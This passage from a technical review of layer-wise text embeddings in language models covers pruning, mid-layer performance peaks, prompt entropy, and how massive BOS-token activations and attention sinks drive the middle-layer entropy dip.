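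Removing layers without any repair makes next-token prediction much worse. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, removed 7 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B. Even when they chose the layers with their own method, average perplexity (the exponential of the average next-token loss) rose from 8.5 to 42. They also found that similar layers sit close together in Llama and Mistral models but are spread across the full depth of Qwen models. This may be why Qwen models tolerated the removal of a single deep block so poorly in Gromov and colleagues' experiments, though Yun and colleagues say the causes of the pattern are unclear.

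Whole layers may not be the best unit to delete, either. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that, in retrieval models with contrastive training, removing feed-forward networks reduces performance less than removing attention or entire layers. Some of the redundancy that L3Prune exploits may therefore be in feed-forward networks at many depths.

L3Prune's results show that a decoder doesn't need its late layers to produce good embeddings once training has adapted the earlier ones. The late layers still contribute when the model generates text. Gromov and colleagues found that next-token loss rose steadily with every layer they removed, even after healing. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, began to fall with the smallest cut, although MMLU accuracy stayed flat.

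Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, tried to reverse this loss. After removing a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B and retraining it on answers from the uncut model, they recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that require writing out an answer. They then retrained all the weights of pruned models on GSM8K problems, which is about the best preparation for that test. The pruned Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the uncut model. The pruned Mistral reached 11.3%, compared with 46.1% for its uncut version.

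The cut also hurt tasks that don't need long chains of reasoning. On sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, where the model only has to produce one digit, average accuracy across three model families fell from 72.5% to 29% after the cut, and retraining brought it back only to 51.1%. Shrestha and colleagues don't claim that full recovery is impossible, and more data or a better training procedure might achieve it. But a cut that lowers an embedding model's score by a fraction of a point can leave a text generator unable to do simple arithmetic reliably.

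## Middle layers against the last layer on 32 embedding tasks

In the four decoders that D K and colleagues tested, some earlier layer had a lower contrastive loss than the last one. But the loss on one collection of text pairs may not show how well a layer works in practice. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) scores every layer on benchmark tasks and proposes a theory of why middle layers do so well.

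### The benchmark result

The comparison included the decoders Pythia and Llama 3, and BERT, an encoder trained to fill in hidden words. It also included Mamba, a state-space model, which has no attention and carries a running summary from one token to the next. The last group was the LLM2Vec models, decoders that BehnamGhader and colleagues had turned into embedding models by giving them two-way attention and training them further.

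The 32 tasks are English tasks from MTEB. Ten are classification tasks, such as sorting bank customers' questions by topic or spotting toxic comments. Nine involve rating how similar two sentences are, six grouping texts by subject, four reranking a short list of candidates, and three deciding whether two texts match. None involves searching a large collection for a passage, although data for that kind of search makes up much of the data behind D K and colleagues' curve. The average score also combines different readouts. For classification tasks, MTEB trains a linear classifier on the embeddings, so those scores are a form of probe accuracy, but it compares sentences using plain cosine similarity.

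On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle. The pattern held for all the architectures tested.

The first finding, that some earlier layer beats the last, would hold for nearly every task even if depth made no difference. If the scores of a model's 24 layers fell in random order, the last layer would score highest on only about one task in 24. The average over all 32 tasks is better evidence because lucky results at single layers mostly cancel out, and it also peaks before the last layer. Choosing the best layer on the same tasks used to measure the gain still exaggerates that gain somewhat.

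### Prompt entropy and the other measures

To explain the result, Skean and colleagues measured how each layer arranges its vectors. Their main measure, prompt entropy, describes how evenly the token vectors of one prompt spread over different directions. Stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix $Z$ and compute the Gram matrix $K = ZZ^\top$, which holds the dot product of every pair of tokens. Each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of $K$ gives the amount of squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing the eigenvalues by their sum turns them into shares, and the prompt entropy is the entropy of those shares:

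$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

A prompt of just two tokens shows how the measure behaves:

| The two token vectors | Eigenvalues | Shares | Prompt entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 1, at right angles | 1 and 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Length 1, cosine of 0.8 | 1.8 and 0.2 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Length 1, same direction | 2 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
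| Lengths 10 and 1, at right angles | 100 and 1 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.06 |

Skean and colleagues call low entropy compression. The name fits the third row, where the two tokens have become identical. In the last row, the tokens' directions differ as much as in the first row, but one token's vector is so long that it accounts for nearly all the squared length. Prompt entropy can therefore fall because of a single very long vector, without any blending of the other tokens. A fall also doesn't imply a loss of information, since Nikolaou and colleagues proved that decoders keep different prompts distinct.

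Curvature is the average angle at which the path turns as it goes from one token's vector to the next. For the remaining measures, Skean and colleagues made two damaged copies of each prompt by adding random typing errors and stray spaces, so that "quick" might become "quDUk", and compared the copies' embeddings. InfoNCE is the contrastive loss with the two copies as the matching pair. LiDAR compares the distance between different prompts with the distance between copies of the same prompt. DiME compares the true pairs of copies with pairs matched at random.

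On text from Wikipedia, prompt entropy in Pythia-410M falls steeply in the middle layers and then recovers, while in BERT it stays high throughout. Skean and colleagues describe Mamba inconsistently, in one place as flatter than Pythia and in another as changing just as markedly. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the larger ones have deeper dips. As Pythia-410M trains from step 1 to step 143,000, entropy in the middle layers falls steadily and the path from token to token becomes smoother, while the first layers change little after an early period. Skean and colleagues tracked these measures over training but not the task scores, so it is unclear whether the middle layers became good at the tasks as the dip deepened.

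### Do the measures explain the scores?

For Pythia-410M, Skean and colleagues compared each measure with the task scores using distance correlation, which runs from 0 for independent quantities to 1 for strongly dependent ones. All the measures correlated strongly with the scores. DiME had the highest correlation, and curvature and InfoNCE were also high. In BERT, the highest were LiDAR and dataset entropy, which applies the entropy formula to the average vectors of many prompts.

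These correlations are weak evidence of causation. Pythia-410M has 24 layers, so each correlation uses only about two dozen points, and neighbouring layers resemble each other. Any two curves that bend once near the middle will look strongly related over so few points, whether or not one quantity affects the other.

Distance correlation also doesn't show whether a relationship is positive or negative. Skean and colleagues report two other correlations that do, and in both, every measure except InfoNCE falls as task scores rise. For entropy and curvature, this fits the idea that compression helps. But LiDAR and DiME are high when two damaged copies of a text can be identified as the same text from a layer's representations, so this was harder in the layers with the best task scores. If the InfoNCE figure is the loss itself, its positive correlation also supports this. Robustness to typing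 errors therefore can't explain why this model's middle layers score well, although it is one of the properties of a good representation in the theory.

The theory is also unclear about whether high or low entropy should help. Skean and colleagues derive the bound

$$\log N - \text{InfoNCE} \le I(X;Z) \le H(Z)$$

where $N$ is the number of samples, $I(X;Z)$ is the mutual information between prompts and their representations, and $H(Z)$ corresponds to dataset entropy. By this bound, a layer needs high entropy across prompts to reach a low InfoNCE loss. They credit the low prompt entropy in Pythia's middle layers with filtering out noise. Yet when they find that Qwen 2.5-Math, a version of Qwen 2.5 with extra training in mathematics and step-by-step reasoning, has higher prompt entropy than the original, they take the higher value as a sign of richer context. Two LLM2Vec versions of Llama 3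 raise the same difficulty. Both had extra training to make them better at embedding, but one has higher prompt entropy than the original Llama 3 and the other has lower.

### The explanation from next-token training

Skean and colleagues argue that next-token training makes a decoder compress its input in the middle layers, which keeps the important features and discards noise and detail. In their account, the last layers then specialise in predicting the next token, so the best embeddings come after the compression but before this specialisation.

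BERT does not fit the first part of the explanation well. Its prompt entropy barely dips, yet its intermediate layers also beat its last layer, so a dip is not necessary for the middle layers to do well. The second part fits BERT better, because filling in hidden words also differs from comparing texts, and the last layers could specialise in that task.

The main evidence that next-token training causes the mid-layer peak comes from image models. Skean and colleagues trained probes on every layer of five such models to classify pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy rose steadily to the last layer in four of them: ViT, which learned from labels; BEiT and MAE, which learned to reconstruct hidden patches of an image; and DINOv2, which learned to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image. The fifth, AIM, predicts an image patch by patch,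 much as a decoder predicts text. Its accuracy peaked in the middle layers, where prompt entropy also dipped. Skean and colleagues conclude that autoregressive training (predicting each piece from the ones before it) drives the pattern, whatever the kind of data.

The comparison shows that the pattern isn't unique to language. But the five models differ in their training images and other design details, and only one is autoregressive. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) suggests that variety in the training data matters. Its method for choosing useful layers, described below, favoured the last layers of MAE and ViT, which were trained only on ImageNet images. In CLIP, which was trained to match 400 million varied images with their captions, the method chose the fifth, sixth and seventh of 12 layers for recognising car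 models, and accuracy rose from 50.5% with the last layer to 60.0%. CLIP isn't autoregressive, so a model's most useful layers can be in the middle without autoregressive training.

Data variety doesn't explain all of their results either. DeiT was trained only on ImageNet, but the method selected neither of its last two layers. In DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images, it selected the last layer first. A cleaner experiment would train one architecture twice on the same images, once to predict the next patch and once to fill in hidden patches, and compare the two curves.

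### The best layer in decoders without embedding training

Newer work on decoders that had no embedding training agrees that the last layer is a poor choice, but the best layer varies with the task and the readout. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, found it near the middle. They fed hidden states from Mistral-7B to an image generator in place of the usual text encoder and had GPT-4o judge how well the pictures matched the prompts:

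| Mistral-7B layer | Match between picture and prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 0.375 |
| 15 | 0.725 |
| 32 | 0.710 |
| 33 (last) | 0.675 |

The scores vary by at most 0.003 between repeated judgements, so the gap between layer 15 and the last layer is much too large to be noise in the judging. Wang and colleagues tested only these four layers, because each one required training a new image generator for about a week on 32 graphics processors, so the true peak could lie anywhere between the first layer and layer 32. The generator received the hidden state of every token, without pooling, and learned how to use these states. The result therefore doesn't depend on cosine similarity, so narrow gaps between similarities can't explain the last layer's low score.

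Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Embeddings*, found the best layers later in the network, though for a different kind of vector. They used value vectors, which attention computes from the hidden states and then averages. For each text they took the plain average of a layer's value vectors. On LLaMA-2-7B, they also combined the layers within a band of depth and averaged the scores over 14 tasks:

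| Depth of the layers used | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0–20% | 42.4 |
| 20–50% | 42.1 |
| 50–85% | 51.8 |
| 85–100% | 49.4 |

They chose layers 20 to 27 of 32 for this model. For Qwen-3-8B, they chose five layers between 26 and 31, closer to the end, although its reranking scores peaked at much earlier layers. They chose the layers using separate data, which avoids inflating the scores by selecting the best layers on the test tasks. In both models, using the chosen layers scored about 2 points higher than averaging every layer.

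This late-middle peak may not apply to hidden states. Averaged over the same chosen layers of LLaMA-2-7B, hidden states scored 33.1 and value vectors 52.3. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also cut long documents in two and tested whether each layer could match the first part with the second. Value vectors improved steadily with depth, while hidden states did better only in the earliest layers, then declined quickly and recovered only partly.

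This second curve is relevant to the hump that D K and colleagues found. The matching test counts how often the right text ranks first or among the first few, so narrower gaps between similarities don't change the result if the order stays the same. Some of the hump may therefore reflect embeddings that are worse at matching texts. A large shared vector could still be responsible if its size differs from text to text, because it would then change the ranking too.

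Prompting can shift the best layer close to the last one. In *ReverseEOL*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) placed each text in a sentence that ends "means in one word:" and used the last token's hidden state as the embedding. They tested different layers of LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B on seven sets of sentence pairs. The second-to-last layer was the best or very close to it, and the last layer was never the best.

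Adding a prompt raised the score of the last token's hidden state at layer 27 of LLaMA-2-7B from 31.9 to 74.9. With the same prompt, averaging the hidden states of all the tokens scored only 51.5. The prompt calls for a next word that sums up the text, so the computation that predicts this word also produces a useful embedding. The embedding should therefore keep improving through the late layers. The last layer still does worse, which is consistent with the suggestion from the pruning studies that it mainly adapts the hidden state to the unembedding.

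### The best layer in models trained to embed

If the last layer does badly because its training suits it to prediction, then training it to embed should make it the best layer for embedding. Zhang, Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think*, provide evidence from models that search for images and scanned documents. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B was made from Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a model that generates text about images, by contrastive training through the last token of the final layer. They compared the two models using only the final hidden states of every token except the last. The original model ranked the right result first in 15.6% of image searches, and the embedding model did so in 61.2%. On document search, the original scored 7.9 out of 100 and the embedding model scored 68.7.

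This is a better test of the training objective than the comparison of five image models, because the two models share an architecture and a starting point. The extra training also used new data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the objective completely. Zhang, Kam and colleagues report no scores for the original's intermediate layers, which might have done much better than its last layer.

They did score several layers of the embedding model on 24 document-search tasks. The score for a query and a document has two parts. One is the similarity of their pooled vectors, each taken from a single token. The other matches each token of the query with the most similar token of the document and averages those similarities. They first took both parts from the same layer, then kept the pooled vector at the last layer and varied only the layer of the other tokens:

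| Layer (of 28) | Both parts from this layer | Only the token matching from this layer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.6 | 79.4 |
| 8 | 62.3 | 79.8 |
| 12 | 64.8 | 79.7 |
| 16 | 60.7 | 79.7 |
| 20 | 72.3 | 80.2 |
| 24 | 76.3 | 80.0 |
| 28 (last) | 80.1 | 80.1 |

When both parts come from the same layer, the last layer scores clearly highest, as the specialisation account predicts. The dip at layer 16 shows that unevenness across the middle layers can persist through embedding training, at least in this model. The scores in the right-hand column barely change, largely because the last layer's pooled vector already accounts for most of the performance, and layer 20's lead of 0.1 there is too small to matter.

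Zhang, Kam and colleagues also tried changing only the layer used for token matching in two other embedding models, which they tested on ten document tasks. In jina-embeddings-v4, the last of 36 layers scored 89.4, and none of the earlier layers they tested exceeded 86.9. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B peaked at layer 28, with 88.2 against 87.9 at layer 36. Because the pooled vector still came from the last layer, these results only show which layer's token vectors are most useful to add to it.

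The results also fit D K and colleagues' pruning experiments. Using an intermediate layer of a finished embedding model without retraining lowers the scores, by 3.8 points at layer 24 in the table. D K and colleagues trained each model after cutting it, so the training could make whichever layer came last into a good embedding layer. A layer's score therefore depends partly on where the training loss was applied, and a middle layer that does best in an ordinary decoder may no longer do best after embedding training.

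### Combining several layers

Combining layers can work better than using any single layer if different layers are good at different things. Wang and colleagues found this in their image experiment. When they rescaled Mistral-7B's hidden states at each layer and averaged all the layers, the score was 0.769, compared with 0.725 for layer 15 alone. A plain average scored only 0.731, probably because the layers with the longest vectors dominated it. Combining layers also raised the score of an embedding model built from Gemma 2, from 0.737 with the last layer to 0.789. That model's embedding training had been on text tasks, so there was no particular reason to expect its last layer to be the best source for generating images.

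Batra and colleagues select a few layers instead of averaging them all. Their method, Layer-wise Optimal Embedding Selection (LOES), uses labelled examples from the task and gives each layer $\ell$ a score, where lower is better:

$$\text{Score}(\ell) = \text{Loss}_\ell + \alpha\,(1 - \text{Iso}_\ell) + \gamma\,\text{Red}_\ell - \eta\,\text{Tri}_\ell$$

The loss is the error that remains when a simple linear regression predicts the labels from that layer. $\text{Iso}$ is high when the layer's vectors spread evenly over many directions. $\text{Red}$ measures overlap with the layers already chosen, and $\text{Tri}$ is high when the class averages lie far apart in several directions. The constants $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\eta$ set the weight of each term. After choosing the best layer, LOES removes whatever that layer can account for from the others, then looks for the layer that best reduces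 the remaining error. It repeats this until it has three or four layers, then joins their vectors end to end. A linear classifier learns from the joined vectors.

Batra and colleagues compared LOES with choosing four layers by entropy or curvature, as Skean and colleagues' theory would suggest. They used two encoders and seven MTEB classification tasks:

| Layers used | ModernBERT, average accuracy | BERT-large, average accuracy |
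|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 54.3% | 67.6% |
| Last four | 56.3% | 70.1% |
| Four chosen by curvature | 55.7% | 72.1% |
| Four chosen by entropy | 61.1% | 71.3% |
| Four chosen by LOES | 64.9% | 73.3% |

LOES has the advantage of seeing the labels, which the other two measures don't use, so a comparison with random choice is more informative. On MTOP, a set of requests to a digital assistant, four randomly chosen layers of ModernBERT reached 93.9%, compared with 91.9% for layers chosen by entropy and 94.5% for layers chosen by LOES. On a similar task from Amazon, the figures were 77.5%, 74.6% and 78.5%. Choosing layers by entropy was thus worse than choosing them at random on both tasks, and most of the improvement over the last layer came from using several layers at different depths.

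The result shows that an entropy curve alone is an unreliable way to pick layers. It doesn't refute the compression account for decoders, because these models are encoders and the entropy dip is much deeper in decoders. The layers LOES chose also varied with the model and the task. For MTOP, they were mostly early in ModernBERT but mostly late in BERT-large, although both models were trained to predict masked words.

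## Massive activations and the fall in entropy

Prompt entropy falls substantially in the middle layers of decoders, though low entropy is a poor guide to choosing layers. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced this fall to the BOS token. In the decoders they studied, the norm of its hidden state becomes hundreds or thousands of times larger than those of the other tokens, which alone brings the entropy close to zero.

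### One very long vector

The length comes from massive activations, which are very large values in a few coordinates of one token's hidden state. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports values of around 3,000, at least a thousand times the typical size. They always appear in the same coordinates of a given model, such as 138, 378 and 447 in GPT-2.

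The token with the massive activation is usually the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. Under causal attention, BOS cannot attend to later tokens, so if every text begins with the same BOS token, its hidden state at each layer is also the same in every text. This is why Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the jump occurs at the same layer for every prompt in a given model, such as layer 5 in Pythia-410M.

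The same token also attracts attention. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, each averaging over the tokens with its own weights. A head's weights must add up to 1, so it always has to attend to something. In the middle layers, many heads put much of their weight on BOS, which carries no meaning, a pattern called an attention sink. The value vectors that BOS contributes to the average are close to zero, so a head that attends mainly to BOS adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

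Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues count a head as a sink if it gives BOS at least 30% of its attention, averaged over all positions in the text. The sink rate is the share of a layer's heads that are sinks. They measured the sink rate, the entropy and the length of the BOS vector at every layer of six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, using 7,500 school mathematics problems. Once the BOS vector had grown by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, usually within the first few layers, entropy dropped sharply and the sink rate rose to nearly 1. The curves were similar for code, web text and harder mathematics, and for three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, though they tested these larger models on only one prompt.

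Changes in BOS length from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy. Their correlation with changes in the sink rate one layer later was weaker, at 0.58. The lag makes sense because attention in one layer reads the hidden states that the previous layer produced. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* also found that massive activations appeared two layers before the sinks in GPT-2, one layer before them in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama.

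Normalisation is a likely link between the two. Most decoders rescale each hidden state before attention uses it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that this step turns the hidden state of a token with a massive activation into a sparse vector that hardly varies, which gives the attention heads a stable target. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) gives a similar account, in which the first token's vector grows abruptly at one layer and attention sinks appear in later layers.

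### Why the entropy has to fall

Write a prompt's hidden states at one layer as the rows of a matrix $X$, with BOS as row $x_0$ and the other tokens as rows $x_1, x_2$ and so on. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

where

- $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of $X$, so $\sigma_1^2$ is the squared length that lies along the prompt's most dominant direction;
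- $M = \lVert x_0 \rVert^2$ is the squared length of the BOS vector;
- $R = \sum_{i \ne 0} \lVert x_i \rVert^2$ is the total squared length of all the other tokens;
- $\alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \ne 0} \lVert x_i \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta_i$ measures how well the other tokens line up with BOS, where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$. It runs from 0, when they are all at right angles to BOS, to 1, when they all lie along the same line.

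By definition, the dominant direction captures at least as much squared length as any other direction. The direction of BOS captures all of BOS's squared length, $M$, and a share $\cos^2\theta_i$ of every other token's. The other tokens' contributions add up to $\alpha R$, so the dominant direction captures at least $M + \alpha R$.

The total squared length is $M + R$, so the dominant direction's share of it is at least

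$$p = \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R} = \frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}, \qquad c = \frac{M}{R}$$

The entropy is the same quantity as the prompt entropy that Skean and colleagues used. If $r$ is the number of non-zero singular values, it satisfies

$$H(X) \le h(p) + (1-p)\log(r-1), \qquad h(p) = p\log\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log\frac{1}{1-p}$$

Here $h(p)$ is the entropy of the split between the dominant direction and the rest. The other term is the most entropy the remaining directions can add, which they reach when they share what is left equally. The bound requires $p$ to be at least $1/r$, which a massive activation easily satisfies.

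Suppose a prompt has a BOS vector of length 1,000 and 99 other tokens of length 1, with all 100 vectors at right angles to each other. Then $M = 1{,}000{,}000$, $R = 99$ and $\alpha = 0$, which makes $p$ about 0.9999. The entropy is at most about 0.0015 nats (the unit that natural logarithms give), against a maximum of $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. Shorter BOS vectors have a smaller effect:

| Length of BOS | Share of squared length, $p$ | Entropy of all 100 tokens | Entropy without BOS |
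|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.60 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.98 | 4.60 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 4.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.9999 | 0.0015 | 4.60 |

The matrix in the last row looks as if it has collapsed to a single direction, even though the 99 content tokens (those other than BOS) are spread out as evenly as possible. If those tokens all pointed the same way, at right angles to BOS, the entropy would be about 0.0010 instead of 0.0015, a difference too small to see on a plot. A low entropy is therefore very weak evidence about how the content tokens are spread unless BOS is left out of the calculation.

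Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared the bound with the measured entropy at each layer of Pythia-410M on 100 texts. The bound was loose in the early layers but nearly exact in the middle ones. The term $\alpha R$ stayed small compared with $M$, so the dip in entropy comes mainly from the length of the BOS vector, and the alignment of the other tokens has little effect. Prompt entropy in the middle layers is therefore mostly an indirect measure of that length.

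This makes it harder to interpret the deeper dips that Skean and colleagues found in larger models and later in training. A BOS vector that grew longer relative to the other tokens could produce these dips without any change in how the model represents the text. The content tokens might be compressed as well, but the entropy of the whole prompt is the wrong way to measure that.

### Removing the massive activation

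The theorem is about geometry and doesn't depend on what produces the long vector. To find its source and its effect on attention, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues changed the models. At the layers where the BOS vector jumps, they left out the feed-forward network's contribution to BOS and kept everything else:

$$x_{\text{BOS}}^{(\ell+1)} = x_{\text{BOS}}^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}(x_{\text{BOS}})$$

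In LLaMA3-8B, removing only this contribution at the first layer kept BOS within twice the length of the other tokens at every layer, whereas it is normally at least a hundred times as long. The entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the sink rate fell from between 0.85 and 1 to zero.

The text gives this entropy in bits, but figures elsewhere in the paper label it "normalized entropy", so the 0.5 may be a fraction of the maximum. In that case, the intervention left the hidden states fairly well spread out. If the value is half a bit, a single direction still accounted for at least 89% of the squared length. The fraction seems more likely, because with BOS no more than twice as long as the other tokens, half a bit would require nearly all the tokens to lie along one line.

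Other models build up the long vector in stages. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to intervene at two layers in Qwen2-7B and four in Pythia-410M, and removing just one stage undid only part of the compression. In Pythia-410M, they also capped the largest values in the BOS vector at various levels. Lower caps gave higher entropy and, less consistently, fewer sinks.

These experiments are good evidence that massive activations cause the entropy dip, which the theorem already gives reason to expect. The evidence that they also cause sinks is more mixed. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues mention exceptions in which sinks persisted after the entropy had recovered. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* describes other forms of normalisation that suppress massive activations but leave a robust rate of sinks, with no loss of performance. It calls the link between the two "incidental rather than necessary".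 Removing a long BOS vector may eliminate sinks in a model that already relies on it, even though a model that never had one can form sinks in another way.

### Mixing, compression and refinement

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use these measurements to build an account of what a decoder does at each depth, which they call Mix-Compress-Refine. Massive activations mark the boundaries between its three phases.

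In the mixing phase, up to about 20% of the depth, attention heads spread their weight over many tokens, and each token gathers information from its context. The mixing score measures this spread as the entropy of each token's attention weights, averaged over tokens and heads. The entropy is high when a head attends to many tokens equally. The score starts at 0.7 to 0.75 and then falls abruptly to between 0.3 and 0.4. In some models the phase lasts only one layer.

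The compression phase runs from about 20% to 85% of the depth. In this phase the BOS vector is very long, entropy is low and most heads are sinks. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe mixing as halted here and suggest that this keeps repeated averaging from making tokens too similar. "Halted" is too strong, because the mixing score is still 0.3 to 0.4 and a head can count as a sink while giving 70% of its attention to other tokens. The researchers also found that the strength of the middle-layer sinks varies with the prompt, whereas the amount of early mixing barely does, so some heads that are idle on one text may be active on another.

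In the refinement phase, roughly the last 15% of the depth, the gap in length between BOS and the other tokens narrows, and entropy rises again. BOS typically goes from more than 1,000 times the average token's length to less than 10 times, mostly because the other tokens grow, starting at around 40–60% of the depth. BOS itself shrinks only a little, if at all. Many heads now attend mainly to the token itself or to the one just before it, which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret as a way to adjust each token for its own prediction.

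The boundaries fit some models loosely. In LLaMA3-8B, nearly every layer has a very long BOS vector, so there is hardly any mixing phase. Gemma-7B starts with long vectors for all tokens and reaches the same imbalance by shrinking every one except BOS. Bloom-1.7B returns to broad mixing at the end, probably because it lacks the rotary position encoding that helps the other models attend to specific positions. The account describes a common pattern but doesn't explain why training produces it.

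GPT-OSS has massive activations, the entropy dip, and sinks on BOS, even though its designers gave each head a built-in way to attend to nothing. This suggests that massive activations do more than create sinks. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that the model uses the long vector as a constant term that later layers can use.

### Does compression make better embeddings?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use the three phases to explain why middle layers do well on embedding tasks. They trained a linear probe at each layer of five decoders, from Pythia-410M to LLaMA3-8B, on four sets of multiple-choice questions and a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment. They also repeated Skean and colleagues' test on 32 MTEB tasks with these models, most of which are much larger than the Pythia models in the original study. In both experiments, performance peaked between 25% and 75% of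 the way through the model, and the best layers beat early and late ones by 10–20%. Next-token loss, however, kept falling up to the last layer.

This extends the mid-layer peak to larger decoders, but it is weaker evidence for the role of compression. The compression phase covers 65% of the depth, so a randomly chosen layer would fall inside it about two times in three. Also, in LLaMA3-8B the long BOS vector appears at the first layer. If low entropy were enough to make a good embedding, the second and third layers should already do well, but the peak comes much later, so something else must improve between those layers and the middle of the network.

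Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that compression helps embedding tasks by keeping a few important directions and discarding irrelevant information. This compression would have to occur in the content tokens, since BOS has the same hidden state in every text and so can't distinguish one text from another. But their theorem shows that entropy can fall without any change in the content tokens, and they offer no separate evidence that the content tokens occupy fewer directions in the layers that give the best embeddings.

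The ablation could have tested directly whether compression improves embeddings, but the paper reports only its effect on entropy, sinks and the length of the BOS vector, and gives no embedding scores for the altered models. There is a proof that a long vector lowers entropy and partial experimental support for the claim that it produces sinks. The claim that compression improves embeddings rests on compression and better embeddings appearing at roughly the same depth.

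A fall in embedding scores after the ablation would be hard to interpret. The later layers were trained with a long BOS vector, so removing it could damage them for reasons unrelated to compression. Unchanged scores would be more informative, because they would show that embeddings don't need the dip in entropy. The models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* offer a cleaner comparison because they were trained without massive activations from the start. If their embedding scores also peaked in the middle layers, the long BOS vector could not be the reason.

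### Could the BOS token cause the hump in the contrastive loss?

A BOS vector of length 1,000 is an obvious candidate for the large shared vector that might cause the hump in the drop-rise-drop curve. What follows is an inference that neither Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues nor D K and colleagues test.

The effect depends strongly on how the tokens are averaged. The position weights that D K and colleagues used give BOS the smallest weight of all. Take two unrelated texts with $S$ tokens each, including BOS. As before, BOS has length 1,000, the other tokens have length 1, and all the content tokens are at right angles to BOS and to each other. The similarity of the two embeddings comes entirely from BOS and works out as

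$$\frac{1{,}000^2}{1{,}000^2 + (2^2 + 3^2 + \dots + S^2)}$$

With a plain average, each square in the brackets is replaced by 1.

| Tokens per text | Similarity with position weights | Similarity with a plain average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.997 | 0.99998 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.9999 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.9995 |

A good layer should give these unrelated pairs a similarity near zero. With position weights, BOS dominates the embeddings of short texts and hardly affects those of long ones. The vectors of real content tokens partly share a direction, which makes their average longer and reduces the influence of BOS. If they all pointed the same way, BOS would contribute only about 4% of the squared length of a 100-token embedding.

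This dependence on length could worsen the ranking as well as narrow the gaps. In the same example, a 20-token query has a similarity of 0.997 to any unrelated 20-token passage but at most 0.89 to a 100-token passage, even one whose content matches perfectly, so the unrelated passage would rank higher. The collection used for the curve contains both short questions and long documents, so a pooled BOS vector could raise the loss substantially.

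All this requires BOS to be one of the averaged tokens, and D K and colleagues don't say whether it was in either version of their paper. In their benchmark tests, they left instruction tokens out of the average. If an instruction comes between BOS and the text, code that averages only the tokens after the instruction would drop BOS too. Their released code should show whether BOS was included for the curve. If they included BOS for documents but not for queries, the gaps would still narrow, because the long BOS component would pull every document's embedding away from the query's.

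Leaving out BOS might not remove every massive activation, since they can also occur on punctuation and other special tokens. Those tokens come later in the text and so receive more weight. Models also differ in how they treat the first token. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that Gemma-7B and two Gemma-2 models have no massive activations when the text lacks a BOS token, while Gemma-3 models still have smaller ones.

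The timing is a bigger difficulty for the hypothesis. In LLaMA3-8B, BOS is very long from the first layer, but the contrastive loss keeps falling until layer 5 and only then rises, to a high point around layer 15. In Qwen2-7B, the feed-forward networks that create the long vector are in the fourth and fifth layers, and the loss reaches its first low point at layer 10. The BOS vector also stays long well beyond the hump, while the loss falls again to its second low point. Massive activations start earlier and last longer than the rise, so their presence alone can't produce the shape. (D K and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of these models, in which the timing could differ somewhat.)

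The BOS token's share of the average might follow the loss curve more closely than the token's length does. The content tokens start to grow at 40–60% of the depth (layers 13 to 19 of a 32-layer model), which would shrink BOS's share just as the loss begins its second fall. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' measurements don't explain the earlier rise in the same way, and the last rise goes against the hypothesis because the loss climbs in the final layers, where BOS's share is smallest.

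A pooled BOS vector could therefore explain at most part of the hump. Replotting the curve without BOS in the average would show how much. Subtracting the average embedding from every text would be a less reliable check, because the size of the BOS component differs between short and long texts.

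## A 2026 study that found a weak region in the middle

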